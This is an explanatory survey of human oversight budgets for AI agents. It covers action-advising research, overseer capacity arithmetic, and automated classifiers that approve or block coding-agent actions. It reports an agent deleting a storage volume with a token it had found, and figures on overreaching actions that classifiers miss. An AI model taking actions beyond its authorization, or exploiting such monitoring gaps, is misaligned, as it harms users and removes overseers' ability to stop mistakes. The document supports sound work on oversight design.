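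This kind of trial and error is called reinforcement learning. At each step the agent observes its current situation, called the state, takes an action and receives a reward. Many agents learn by estimating the action value Q(s, a), which is the total reward they can expect if they take action a in state s and act well afterwards. Once its estimates are accurate, the agent only has to pick the action with the highest Q. Until then it also takes some random actions, in case one is better than its estimate. Training usually consists of many episodes, such as games, that each start afresh.

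### Rules for spending the budget

Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, proposed several rules for the teacher. With early advising, it gives advice on the first B steps and then stops, on the grounds that a beginner has the most to learn. With importance advising, it saves its advice for states where the choice of action matters. It measures this with its own Q values:

I(s) = max over a of Q(s, a) − min over a of Q(s, a)

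The teacher gives advice only if I(s) reaches a threshold.

Suppose a delivery robot passes four junctions on every trip. At each one it can turn the right way or take a detour that rejoins the route before the next junction. Each minute of travel costs one point, so the teacher's Q values are the minutes remaining, with a minus sign:

| Junction | Q of the right turn | Q of the detour | I(s) |
|---|---|---|---|
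| 1 | −20 | −21 | 1 |
| 2 | −15 | −16 | 1 |
| 3 | −10 | −20 | 10 |
| 4 | −5 | −7 | 2 |

With a budget of four, early advising gives the robot advice at all four junctions on the first trip. Importance advising with a threshold of 5 gives it advice at the third junction on each of the first four trips. A robot that guesses at every junction loses 7 minutes a trip on average, or 28 over four trips. If it learns so slowly that it keeps guessing wherever it has no advice, early advising saves 7 of those minutes and importance advising saves 20. But if it remembers advice after receiving it once, early advising saves all 28. Importance advising still saves only 20, because the last three pieces of advice repeat the first and the robot keeps losing 2 minutes a trip at the other junctions.

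I(s) is based on the worst available action, which the student may not have intended to take, so advice can be wasted. Mistake correction avoids this by having the student announce its next action. The teacher responds only if the action is wrong and the state is important enough. If the student can't announce its actions, the teacher can try to predict them from past behaviour, which Torrey and Taylor call predictive advising.

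### Results in Pac-Man and Mountain Car

Torrey and Taylor tested these rules using trained programs as teachers. In Pac-Man, the budget was 1,000 pieces of advice, about half the number of steps in one well-played game, and the students trained for 1,000 games. Some students received a crude description of the game, and others received a better one. An agent can learn to score about 2,600 points with the crude description and about 3,800 with the better one.

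When teacher and student used the same description, importance advising produced slightly faster learning than early advising, and mistake correction did better still. Early advising greatly helped students with the crude description but gave the others no significant benefit. Predictive advising, whose predictions were right about 80 to 85% of the time, also beat importance advising. The comparison somewhat favours the rules with a threshold, because Torrey and Taylor tried ten thresholds for each teacher and reported the best.

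A teacher can also help a student that will eventually surpass it. Teachers with the crude description helped students with the better one learn faster, but only when the teachers targeted the students' actual or predicted mistakes. In Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, the budget was 100 and the differences between the rules were smaller.

In *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017) found in Pac-Man that the quality of a teacher's advice is related not only to its average score but also to how much its performance varies relative to that average.

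### Watching also takes attention

Torrey and Taylor limited the advice mainly because a human student would have limited patience. Their budget does not count the time the teacher spends watching. In one Pac-Man experiment, the best mistake-correcting teacher spread its 1,000 corrections over 100 games. A game can last 2,000 steps, so the teacher may have checked up to 200,000 moves announced by the student. For a person, checking every move would be much like approving every command a coding agent runs.

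In *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* (2016), Amir, Kamar and colleagues therefore measured the teacher's attention separately from the advice given. They counted the states the teacher had to assess and recorded how long the teaching period lasted. The number of states matters more for someone in a self-driving car, who is there anyway but may not be watching the road, while the length of the period matters more for an expert who comes to a laboratory to train a robot.

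They also let the student decide when to ask, using one of three rules:

- **Importance:** the student asks if the gap between its own highest and lowest Q values is large, which suggests that a mistake would be costly.
- **Uncertainty:** it asks if that gap is small, which suggests that it hasn't learned which action is better.
- **Unfamiliarity:** it asks if the state is far from any it has visited before.

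The first two rules use the same gap in opposite ways, and a beginner's Q values are too rough for either to be reliable. In Pac-Man, all three rules improved on learning without advice, but none differed significantly from early advising. Students whose teacher corrected important mistakes did best, averaging 3,056 points after 200 games, compared with 2,688 under the next best rule. But their teacher had to keep watching for 90 games, whereas a teacher that corrected every mistake used up its budget in 10.

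In a joint scheme, the student decides when to ask for the teacher's attention, and the teacher then decides whether the state deserves advice. After giving advice, the teacher keeps watching until the student no longer needs help. Amir and colleagues found that joint schemes required less attention than teacher-led ones and produced similar learning gains.

### Why early advising is hard to beat

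An agent that learns from a game's screen faces too many possible states to list, so deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network to estimate Q. *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* (İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana, 2020) compared rules for when such students should ask for advice in five simplified Atari games. Each student trained for 1.5 million steps and could ask up to 50,000 questions, or about 3% of steps.

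Besides early advising, they tested asking on a random half of steps until the budget ran out, asking when the student's network was uncertain, and asking when the state was new to the student. Their own rule, advice novelty, asks when the state is unlike those in which the student has already received advice. The final scores were:

| Game | No advice | Early | Random | Uncertainty | New state | New advice |
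|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 11.3 | 23.7 | 16.0 | 21.7 | 24.3 | 24.3 |
| Breakout | 54.1 | 59.8 | 86.8 | 86.7 | 92.1 | 97.2 |
| Freeway | 6.7 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 |
| Seaquest | 5.1 | 32.3 | 37.3 | 34.7 | 39.3 | 43.2 |
| Space Invaders | 124.5 | 127.5 | 126.7 | 129.2 | 127.7 | 126.1 |

Advice novelty beat early advising by 20% on average, but almost all of the gain came from Breakout and Seaquest. In Breakout there is little to do while the ball is travelling, so advice on every step is often wasted. In the other three games the two rules did about equally well. The researchers had also tuned the thresholds of the uncertainty and novelty rules for each game, whereas early advising has nothing to tune. Tuning takes trial runs that a company may not be able to afford.

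Early advising works well partly because it lets the student follow the teacher for many consecutive steps. For example, each attempt at a game might last ten moves, with four options per move and a reward only for getting all ten right. With 100 pieces of advice, early advising takes the student to the reward ten times. If the student instead asks on a random half of its moves and guesses on the rest, it gets all ten right in only 0.9% of attempts. Its 100 questions last for about 20 attempts, so it has roughly a 17% chance of reaching the reward before they run out. *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana, 2021) adds that rewards found early give the network more stable values to learn from, which improves all its later learning.

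Even so, early advising can use up a small budget before the student reaches the states that matter, as the same researchers warned in 2020. With a large budget, it can give too much advice, which takes more of the teacher's time and can slow the student's learning. In a small grid world where students trained for 100,000 steps, early advising worked with a budget of 5,000, but performance collapsed with 50,000 because the students got too little practice with their own policies. In Asterix, raising the budget from 50,000 to 250,000 reduced early advising's average score over the course of training by about a quarter.

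The timing of questions matters more if the teacher isn't available from the start. When the grid-world teacher arrived a quarter of the way through training, students that asked when they were uncertain or in a new state failed to benefit, because they had already settled on poor policies and no longer found anything uncertain or new. Students that measured novelty only against states in which they had received advice still learned from the teacher, because states they had visited without advice still counted as new.

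### Reusing old answers

A student can get more from a fixed number of questions by learning to imitate the teacher. Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2020) argue in *Learning by Reusing Previous Advice in Teacher-Student Paradigm* that a student may not master an advised action by taking it only once. Their methods for choosing between exploring, asking and reusing old advice significantly outperformed methods without reuse.

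İlhan and colleagues gave deep-learning students a budget of 10,000 questions, about 0.3% of their training steps. The student asks all of them at the start, then trains a separate network to predict the teacher's action. Later, in about half of its episodes, it uses that network in place of random exploration when the state seems familiar. To judge familiarity, it runs the network 100 times with different parts randomly switched off and measures how much the outputs vary.

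In three Atari games, students reused advice between 67,000 and 105,000 times. In Pong, the final score was −2.8 without advice, 6.7 with early advising and 13.4 with reuse. In Freeway and Enduro, reuse improved only slightly on early advising. The imitated action matched the teacher's actual choice 85% of the time in Freeway but only 54% in Enduro. Imitation with 54% accuracy can still be better than a random move in a game, but it would be a poor basis for a decision that can't be undone.

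In a larger experiment, İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2021), in *Learning on a Budget via Teacher Imitation*, gave students 25,000 questions over five million steps. Students could now reuse advice at any time, not only in place of random moves. The full method also used the imitation network to choose questions, so that the student asked only where the network was unsure. The table gives the average final scores from three runs:

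| Game | No advice | Early advising | Early advising with extended reuse | Reuse and chosen questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 1,066 | 1,131 | 1,102 | 1,184 |
| Freeway | 32.0 | 32.1 | 32.1 | 32.1 |
| Pong | 1.0 | 3.7 | 11.2 | 11.8 |
| Q*bert | 3,155 | 2,278 | 3,764 | 3,814 |
| Seaquest | 4,496 | 6,538 | 8,083 | 8,614 |

In Q*bert, students with early advising alone did worse than students with no advice, but adding reuse raised their scores above the no-advice level. Choosing which questions to ask added little once advice was reused. Except in Enduro, the difference between the last two columns is smaller than the variation between runs. Reuse wasn't always necessary either, since asking at random scored 11.5 in Pong without it.

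### Intervention budgets for language-model agents

Min, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions*, trained a language-model agent to request a limited number of interventions. The agent does simulated household tasks with ambiguous instructions, such as finding an object that someone may have moved. When it requests an intervention, a stronger model chooses the next action. Training has four stages:

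1. The agent attempts the training tasks while calling the stronger model at random, at rates from 0 to 100%, and records which states follow.
2. Another model learns to estimate the chance of success from each state.
3. An algorithm sets a price for each request and works out where help would raise the chance of success by enough to justify it, including the cost of any later requests. It adjusts the price until the expected number of requests fits the budget.
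4. A final model learns to reproduce these decisions on new tasks.

The third stage relies on the equivalence between a budget and a price. It needs no new calls to the stronger model, so a designer can reuse the same records for any budget. On the harder of two sets of tasks, the results were:

| When the agent gets help | Tasks solved, of 40 | Interventions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 12 | 0 |
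| At random | 19 | 1.1 |
| When success looks unlikely | 17 | 1.0 |
| When the trained model requests it | 25 | 1.0 |
| At every step | 27 | 7.8 |

Asking for help when success looked unlikely did no better than asking at random. One intervention would improve the situation just enough for the weak agent to take over again, and the agent would soon get back into trouble. The trained model avoids this because it accounts for what will happen after the help ends.

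The trained method's advantage over random requests depends on the kind of help. When the intervention was a search over possible actions instead of a stronger model, the trained method solved 18 tasks and random requests solved 17, and both used 1.4 interventions per task. The agent meets the budget only on average and can miss it by a wide margin. With a lower penalty per intervention, Min and colleagues expected 1.1 interventions per task, but the agent used 2.2 and solved 24 tasks.

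Training uses far more help than the finished agent does. In the first stage, the agent attempts each of 1,000 tasks three times at each of seven intervention rates. If those tasks take about as many steps as the test tasks, this requires roughly 90,000 interventions. At four minutes each, they would take a person about 6,000 hours.

### If the teacher were a person

Most of the teachers in these experiments are trained programs, which answer immediately, don't tire, and use the same resources for every answer. With a human teacher, the ranking of the rules could change. Suppose an answer takes ten seconds and the teacher needs another 15 minutes to recover from each interruption. Answering 100 questions in one sitting would take about half an hour of the teacher's time, while answering them on 100 separate occasions would take about 25 hours. Early advising may therefore be a better use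 of a person's time than the experiments suggest, if the budget fits in one session. But 25,000 questions at ten seconds each would take almost 70 hours, and the quality of the answers would probably fall long before the end.

People also adjust their teaching to the student. MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, found that whether human trainers approve of an action depends partly on how the learner currently behaves. If people adapt their advice in the same way, a student that imitates its teacher's early answers could keep reusing advice meant for a beginner.

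## Why each agent must ask less as agents multiply and run longer

In most experiments on action advising, each student has its own teacher. A company that runs hundreds of agents is unlikely to hire an overseer for each one, so the agents have to share. As the company adds agents or gives them longer tasks, each agent can ask about a smaller share of its decisions.

### The capacity limit

Suppose a company has N agents that each make a decisions an hour, and m overseers to answer them. Each overseer spends a share u of their working time on queries (the utilization) and takes s minutes to deal with one (the service time). Together the overseers can give 60mu/s answers an hour. The agents make Na decisions an hour, so over time their query rate can't exceed:

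highest query rate = 60mu ÷ (Nas)

With 10 overseers at 80% utilization and two minutes a query, the company can answer 240 questions an hour. If each agent makes 60 decisions an hour, the limits are:

| Agents | Decisions an hour | Highest query rate | Time between one agent's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6,000 | 4% | 25 minutes |
| 1,000 | 60,000 | 0.4% | about 4 hours |
| 10,000 | 600,000 | 0.04% | about 42 hours |

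To keep the rate at 4% with 10,000 agents, the company would need 1,000 overseers. Faster agents have the same effect as more agents, because doubling the number of decisions each agent makes per hour halves the limit.

These overseers do little except answer queries. If the company instead relies on 10 developers who have other work, they might spend a fifth of their time on queries, with each query taking 15 minutes, including the time to recover from the interruption. They could then answer eight queries an hour, so 100 agents could ask about only 0.13% of their decisions. The company can't make up the difference by raising utilization to 100%, because waiting times would become very long.

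### Longer tasks

A budget for each task has a similar effect. If an agent may ask five questions per task, its query rate can be at most 10% on a task of 50 decisions and 0.1% on a task of 5,000.

Some agents have no final decision. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes agents that run indefinitely over many sessions and decide for themselves when to act. A budget for such an agent has to cover a day or a week instead of a task. Agents may also run overnight. A customer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* started an agent at 10 p.m., and it worked until 5 a.m. Unless somebody is on duty, m is zero for those seven hours and the agent can't get any questions answered.

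### What fewer questions do to safety

Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making an error on any decision that nobody reviews. Over 50 decisions, it has about a 0.5% chance of making at least one error. Over 5,000 decisions, the chance is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^5,000 ≈ 39%

The agent's error rate would have to fall to one in a million to bring the longer task back to 0.5%. This assumes that errors are independent. If one misunderstanding tends to cause several errors, fewer runs will contain errors, but those runs will contain more of them.

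Five questions make little difference if the agent asks them about ordinary decisions, since 4,995 others remain, but they help much more if it can tell which decisions are risky. If the five riskiest decisions account for half of the expected errors, accurate answers to those five would reduce the chance of an error from 39% to about 22%.

Adding agents likewise increases the number of errors. At this error rate, 100 agents making 60 decisions an hour produce an error about every 100 minutes, while 10,000 agents produce one every minute. A company can therefore let the query rate fall safely only if its agents become more reliable without help or if each error does less harm. In the theorems on irreparable mistakes, the agent meets the first condition because its stored answers cover new situations more closely as the run goes on. If the query rate falls only because a company has run out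 of overseers, its agents don't become more reliable.

How much harm an error does depends largely on whether someone can undo it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied nearly a million actions by agents using the company's public interface and found that about 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that makes 5,000 decisions takes about 40 irreversible actions. If errors are no more common among those than among other actions, the agent has a 0.4% chance of getting at least one of them wrong, compared with a 39% chance of making an error of any kind. But 10,000 such agents would still make an irreversible mistake about every two hours.

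### How many agents there are and how often they ask

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to company figures reported in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. An automated monitor checked more than a billion agent decisions that month. If both figures cover the same agents, each agent made about 45 decisions an hour, close to the 60 in the example.

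A company would need about 10,000 full-time overseers to answer questions on 4% of a billion decisions a month, at two minutes each. Anthropic instead relies mainly on automated checks. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 over the month. A second system looks at what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, after which about 50 cases a week reach a person. Reviewing those cases takes little more than one full-time person, even at an hour each, while spending two minutes on every flagged transcript would take about 100 people.

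Those 50 cases come from monitoring, so they exclude questions that agents ask the employees who direct them. Anthropic also reported all these numbers about itself. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that the industry has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI work carries risks.

In ordinary use, by contrast, the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, according to Anthropic's study of agent autonomy. A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The 99.9th-percentile turn grew from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then shortened somewhat. Long runs were still rare when Anthropic collected these data, but the company reports that the share of GitHub projects with active coding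 agents has more than doubled since late 2025.

Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex goals as on the simplest. Its query rate per decision can still be low, because Anthropic counted questions per turn. If a turn contains 100 decisions and the agent asks one question in 16% of turns, it asks about 0.16% of its decisions. Anthropic warns that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

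The agent's reasons for stopping suggest which questions a company could avoid:

| Reason for stopping | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

A company could prevent many of the requests for credentials and test results by giving agents suitable access in advance. It would have to limit that access carefully, because the PocketOS agent did its damage with a token it had found.

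People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns to around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving actions to watching and stepping in, but acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks.

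Interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A company should want to see this pattern before it reduces supervision, but a rising success rate doesn't prove that serious mistakes became rarer, because an agent can cause harm while completing a task.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, provides independent evidence on reliability. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the agent is expected to complete half the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds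 itself*, METR later put Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

A 16-hour horizon gives a rough idea of an agent's error rate, though it doesn't measure how long the agent runs or directly show how often it should ask. If a task takes 1,000 decisions and any error ruins it, a 50% success rate implies one error in about 1,440 decisions. If the horizon doubles and longer tasks involve proportionally more decisions, the error rate per decision must have halved. But if a company responds by doubling the length of its tasks, each run is as likely to contain an error as before.

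### Making each answer go further

The capacity limit applies to the number of answers people give, and one answer can settle more than one decision. Suppose 100 purchasing agents all need to know whether the company accepts refurbished laptops. If the first agent asks and stores the manager's answer where the others can find it, the company saves 99 queries. If each answer settles r decisions on average, people can settle up to this share of all decisions:

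share settled by people = 60mur ÷ (Nas)

If r is 100, ten overseers could settle 4% of the decisions made by 10,000 agents, although the agents would still ask about only 0.04% of them. Anthropic's *Agents you can coach* (2026) describes the basic mechanism for this, a memory shared by agents at the software company Asana. The saving depends on how often agents face the same question, and an answer about one customer's refund may not apply to another's.

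Sharing answers also spreads mistakes. If overseers are wrong 5% of the time and answer 1,000 similar questions separately, about 50 of the answers will be wrong. If they answer once for all 1,000, there is a 5% chance that all 1,000 decisions will be wrong. The average number of mistakes is the same, but the company may find 50 scattered mistakes much easier to survive. Before sharing an answer that widely, the company can ask a second person, which takes two more minutes. It should also record when the answer expires and which cases it covers.

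Users of Claude Code often approve commands too broadly. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that lets the agent run certain commands without asking. It counts 5% who allow any command and another 43% who allow, for example, any Python program, which permits almost as much. These rules save a lot of attention, but most approve commands that the user never considered.

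Batching, or answering several questions in one sitting, means fewer interruptions for an overseer who has other work. It does little for someone who answers queries all day, and it works only if the agents have something useful to do while they wait. Answers may also get worse when batches are large. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers reviewed commands from a coding agent, and the researchers replaced one of the commands with a dangerous one. The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts.

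An overseer can also review a plan instead of each step. If a task has 200 steps, approving them at two minutes each takes almost seven hours, whereas reading the plan might take 20 minutes. People appear to read plans more carefully too. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its requests to run individual commands. Some of that gap must come from preference, since a user can dislike a safe plan.

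A plan covers only what the agent expects to do. If the PocketOS agent had submitted a plan before starting, the plan would probably have described work in the test environment, not deleting a storage volume. Plan review therefore works only if the agent stops and asks again when it departs from the plan, or if other software blocks actions that the plan doesn't cover.

### New situations, shared shocks and agents that start agents

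Shared answers help only with questions that someone has already answered. If 0.1% of decisions raise a new question, 10,000 agents produce 600 new questions an hour, and the ten overseers can answer only 240. The share of new questions may also rise as agents enter new kinds of work. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agent actions on Anthropic's public interface, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Software is unusually easy to test, so people may take longer to check for mistakes in fields such as law and medicine.

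The capacity limit is an average, but questions often arrive together. If a bank changes its login page and 10,000 agents each ask one question within ten minutes, ten overseers need about 42 hours to clear them, even if the agents asked almost nothing during the previous month. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 caused a similar surge among robotaxis. Answer sharing can help a great deal when all the agents have the same question, as with the login page, but much less when one event leaves each agent with a different local problem.

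Agents that start other agents can use up the budget faster than a company may expect. Suppose each of 100 agents starts three others, each of those starts three more, and each of those starts another three. Each original agent is now a group of 40, so the company has 4,000 agents, and the highest query rate it can allow per agent falls from 4% to 0.1%. If every new agent also gets its own budget of five questions, one task can generate 200. A designer can prevent this by giving each task a single budget that all its agents share.

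Agents also use human attention when they ask no questions, because people review their work. The technology news site The Decoder reports that human code review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. Overseers who spend their time checking finished work have less time to answer questions, which lowers u in the formula.

### Which actions a person should approve

In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic argues that human approval of every action can't scale and that regulators shouldn't require it, because such a rule would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company would rather regulators focus on whether people can monitor agents effectively and intervene when it matters.

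The capacity formula supports the first part of this argument. If an agent makes 60 decisions an hour and a person takes two minutes to approve each one, every agent needs 2.5 overseers. If each approval took five seconds, one overseer could handle nine or ten agents, but nobody can assess a complicated command in five seconds. In the study of paid testers, people caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while an automated classifier blocked 89% of them. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than developers with something to lose. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run without interruption.

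Simon Willison, an independent software developer, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour, but he points out that the classifier would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

The case for keeping approval is much stronger when it covers only consequential actions. A person who monitors an agent can stop a slow mistake, but the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. Rare requests may also get more careful answers, since the testers did worst after many prompts. Anthropic advises people to still review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its work agent Claude Duet, announced in October 2026, requires approval before certain actions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s Claude Duet Requires Approval for Sensitive Actions* (2026).

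Article 14 of the EU AI Act also does not require approval for every action. It requires providers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for problems, avoid relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it.

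The article requires human confirmation when a remote biometric system identifies someone, for example by matching a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on the match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive the two-person requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. If each check takes two minutes, the ten overseers in the example could confirm 120 matches an hour.

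For other high-risk systems, a provider still has to decide whether a stop button gives people enough control. A stop button may be enough for an agent that drafts rejection letters and holds them until the next day, but not for one that sends each letter immediately, because the letter is sent before the overseer can stop it.

If 0.8% of decisions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's data, a company that wants people to approve every irreversible action needs one overseer for every 50 agents. Ten overseers could cover up to 500 agents, but 10,000 agents would require 200. With only ten overseers for 10,000 agents, the company could review one irreversible action in 20. Many of the others may be harmless, since Anthropic counts an email to a customer as irreversible, but the company would need a reliable way to distinguish those emails from actions like deleting a live database.

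## Training models to predict the overseer's answers

A stored answer settles only the cases it clearly covers. A manager's approval of refurbished laptops doesn't establish whether she would accept refurbished phones. A model trained on many of her past answers can predict her view of the phones, and of other questions nobody has asked her. Amortizing attention means using a fixed number of human answers in this way to guide many later decisions.

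The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Overseers answer a first set of questions, and the company stores each answer with the details of the case.
2. Developers train a model, the predictor, to work out the overseers' answer from those details.
3. The predictor answers routine queries.
4. If the predictor is unsure or the case looks unfamiliar, the query goes to a person.
5. Overseers audit a random sample of the decisions that the predictor settled.
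6. Developers retrain the predictor on the answers from steps 4 and 5.

Suppose overseers give 5,000 answers for training and then audit 1% of a million decisions. At two minutes each, those 15,000 answers take 500 hours, compared with about 33,000 hours for answering all million. If 2% of the decisions are doubtful and go to a person, that adds 20,000 answers, more than training and auditing combined. A second million decisions would need no new training answers if nothing had changed, but the audits and doubtful cases would take as much time as before.

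### A blocker for Atari games

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested whether a model could take over from a person who vetoes an agent's actions. Atari games involve no real harm, so they defined one outcome in each of three games as a catastrophe. The catastrophes were moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the agent's own barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level in Road Runner.

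One of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours. Whenever the agent chose a catastrophic action, the researcher replaced it with a safe one and penalized the agent. The team then trained a neural network, the blocker, to copy these vetoes, and the blocker supervised the agent at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

In Pong and Space Invaders, the supervised agents caused no catastrophes and still learned to play well, while agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 in each game. In Road Runner, the blocker cut deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame but didn't eliminate them.

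The blocker has to stay in place as long as the agent keeps learning. An agent that had mastered Pong still attempted the forbidden move about once every 100 games, because further training made it forget the penalty.

Saunders and colleagues estimate the labour as follows:

human time = time per judgment × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, the overseer spent 0.8 seconds on each observation and needed to see 120 catastrophes, which occurred about once every 166 observations, so the labeling took about four hours. The total was low because the untrained agent kept attempting the forbidden move. Once it had learned to avoid the move, only about one observation in 100,000 was a catastrophe. At that rate, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent might need 100 million frames to find every ledge it can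 fall from, the estimate was at least a year.

The safer an agent is, the more human time it takes to train its blocker. Saunders and colleagues suggest using agents that seek out catastrophes early, possibly after practising in a simulation, and letting the person take a break while the agent is far from danger.

Robotics researchers have since automated more of the overseer's work. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a second agent trains alongside the robot and learns when to step in, what correction to make and when to return control. A person can still take over if both fail.

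### A reward model learned from comparisons

Besides copying vetoes, as a blocker does, a model can learn what people prefer. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which showed better behaviour. A reward model learned to predict these choices, and the agent trained on the predicted reward.

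The reward model gives each clip a score, R, and converts the scores into a probability:

chance that a person prefers clip A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(R_B − R_A))

If clips A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person chooses A is 50%. The chance rises to 73% if A's score is 1 higher and to 95% if it is 3 higher. Training adjusts the scores to fit the choices people made. Because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is much better, the researchers also assumed that 10% of answers were random.

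People judged less than 1% of the agents' behaviour. They made 700 comparisons for each simulated robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game, at three to five seconds each, so each task took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. On the robot tasks, the agents did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. The Atari results were more mixed, and in Q*bert the agent never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are hard to judge. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips without a hand-written reward function, using 900 comparisons made in under an hour.

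People have to keep making comparisons as the agent learns. When all the comparisons were made at the start of training, a Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. Christiano and colleagues therefore asked questions throughout training, at a rate that halved each time the number of steps doubled. The query rate thus tends to zero, and the total number of questions grows logarithmically. Unlike the algorithms of Plaut and colleagues, this method has no proof that the agent is safe.

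### Judging a random fraction of decisions

Paul Christiano applies the same idea to deployed systems in *Human in counterfactual loop*, an essay on Arbital. Whenever the system needs a judgment, it predicts what a person would answer and acts on the prediction. With a small probability, such as 0.001%, it also consults someone. The system uses that person's answer to train the predictor, so the answer can arrive long after the decision. An overseer can therefore spend an hour on a case that the system settled in a second, which lets the predictor learn from careful judgments.

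At a rate of one query per 100,000 decisions, 10,000 agents that together make 600,000 decisions an hour would consult people six times an hour. Christiano thinks a predictor with a good general understanding of people could manage with so few answers. For example, someone who hears a colleague say "Please be careful with those boxes" already knows that the colleague would object to dropping them. A weaker predictor would have to ask much more often.

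In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano explains why the cases a person judges should be chosen at random. If the predictor can't distinguish those cases from the rest, they can't differ systematically, so good performance on them implies good performance overall. Examples collected before deployment don't give this assurance. But the assurance covers only typical performance. A handful of judged cases provide little evidence about rare disasters, and a judgment that arrives after the decision can't prevent an irreversible mistake.

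### Classifiers that approve a coding agent's actions

Developers now use language models in place of people in both training and deployment. In training, an AI judge can compare responses, as in the experiments by Melikidze and colleagues and by Oh and colleagues. A small set of human judgments is enough for a basic check of such a judge. *WebCompass* (2026), a test of web programming, compared three AI judges with people on 200 samples. The best judge cost $4.66 per sample, and its scores had a correlation of 0.93 to 0.96 with human scores. The cheapest cost $1.02 per sample, with a correlation of 0.76 to 0.81. Using an AI judge saves human attention, but at nearly $5 per sample it may not save money.

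In deployment, classifiers approve or block a coding agent's actions in place of the user. Claude Code does this in auto mode, which Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes as the built-in starting mode for sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. File reads and edits inside the project go ahead without a check. For most other actions, a second language model applies written rules and judges whether the user's messages authorize the action. It doesn't receive the agent's own explanations, so they can't persuade it to approve an action.

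The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick verdict and leans towards blocking, and the second reasons about whatever the first has flagged. In March 2026, Anthropic reported both kinds of error:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real cases of overreach missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

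The second stage removes most false alarms but lets dangerous actions through more often. OpenAI made a similar choice for its AI code reviewer, accepting slightly more missed problems because people bypass a check that is slow or raises too many false alarms.

Suppose the classifier checks a million actions, of which 1,000 are dangerous. At these rates it would block about 4,000 harmless actions and 830 dangerous ones, and let the other 170 dangerous actions run. Reviewing every block at two minutes each would take a person about 160 hours. The agent usually finds a safer route by itself, and Claude Code stops for the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic says the agent now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

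The 17% figure comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate for similar actions could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature. The agent works freely inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and a second model reviews its requests to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The reviewer checked 720 of them and approved 713. The agent found a safer alternative after four of the seven refusals and asked the user after the other three, so people answered three questions instead of 720.

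In synthetic tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of overreaching actions. It also approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved themselves, so it rarely blocks requests that users would approve. This agreement doesn't show whether the users were right to approve them.

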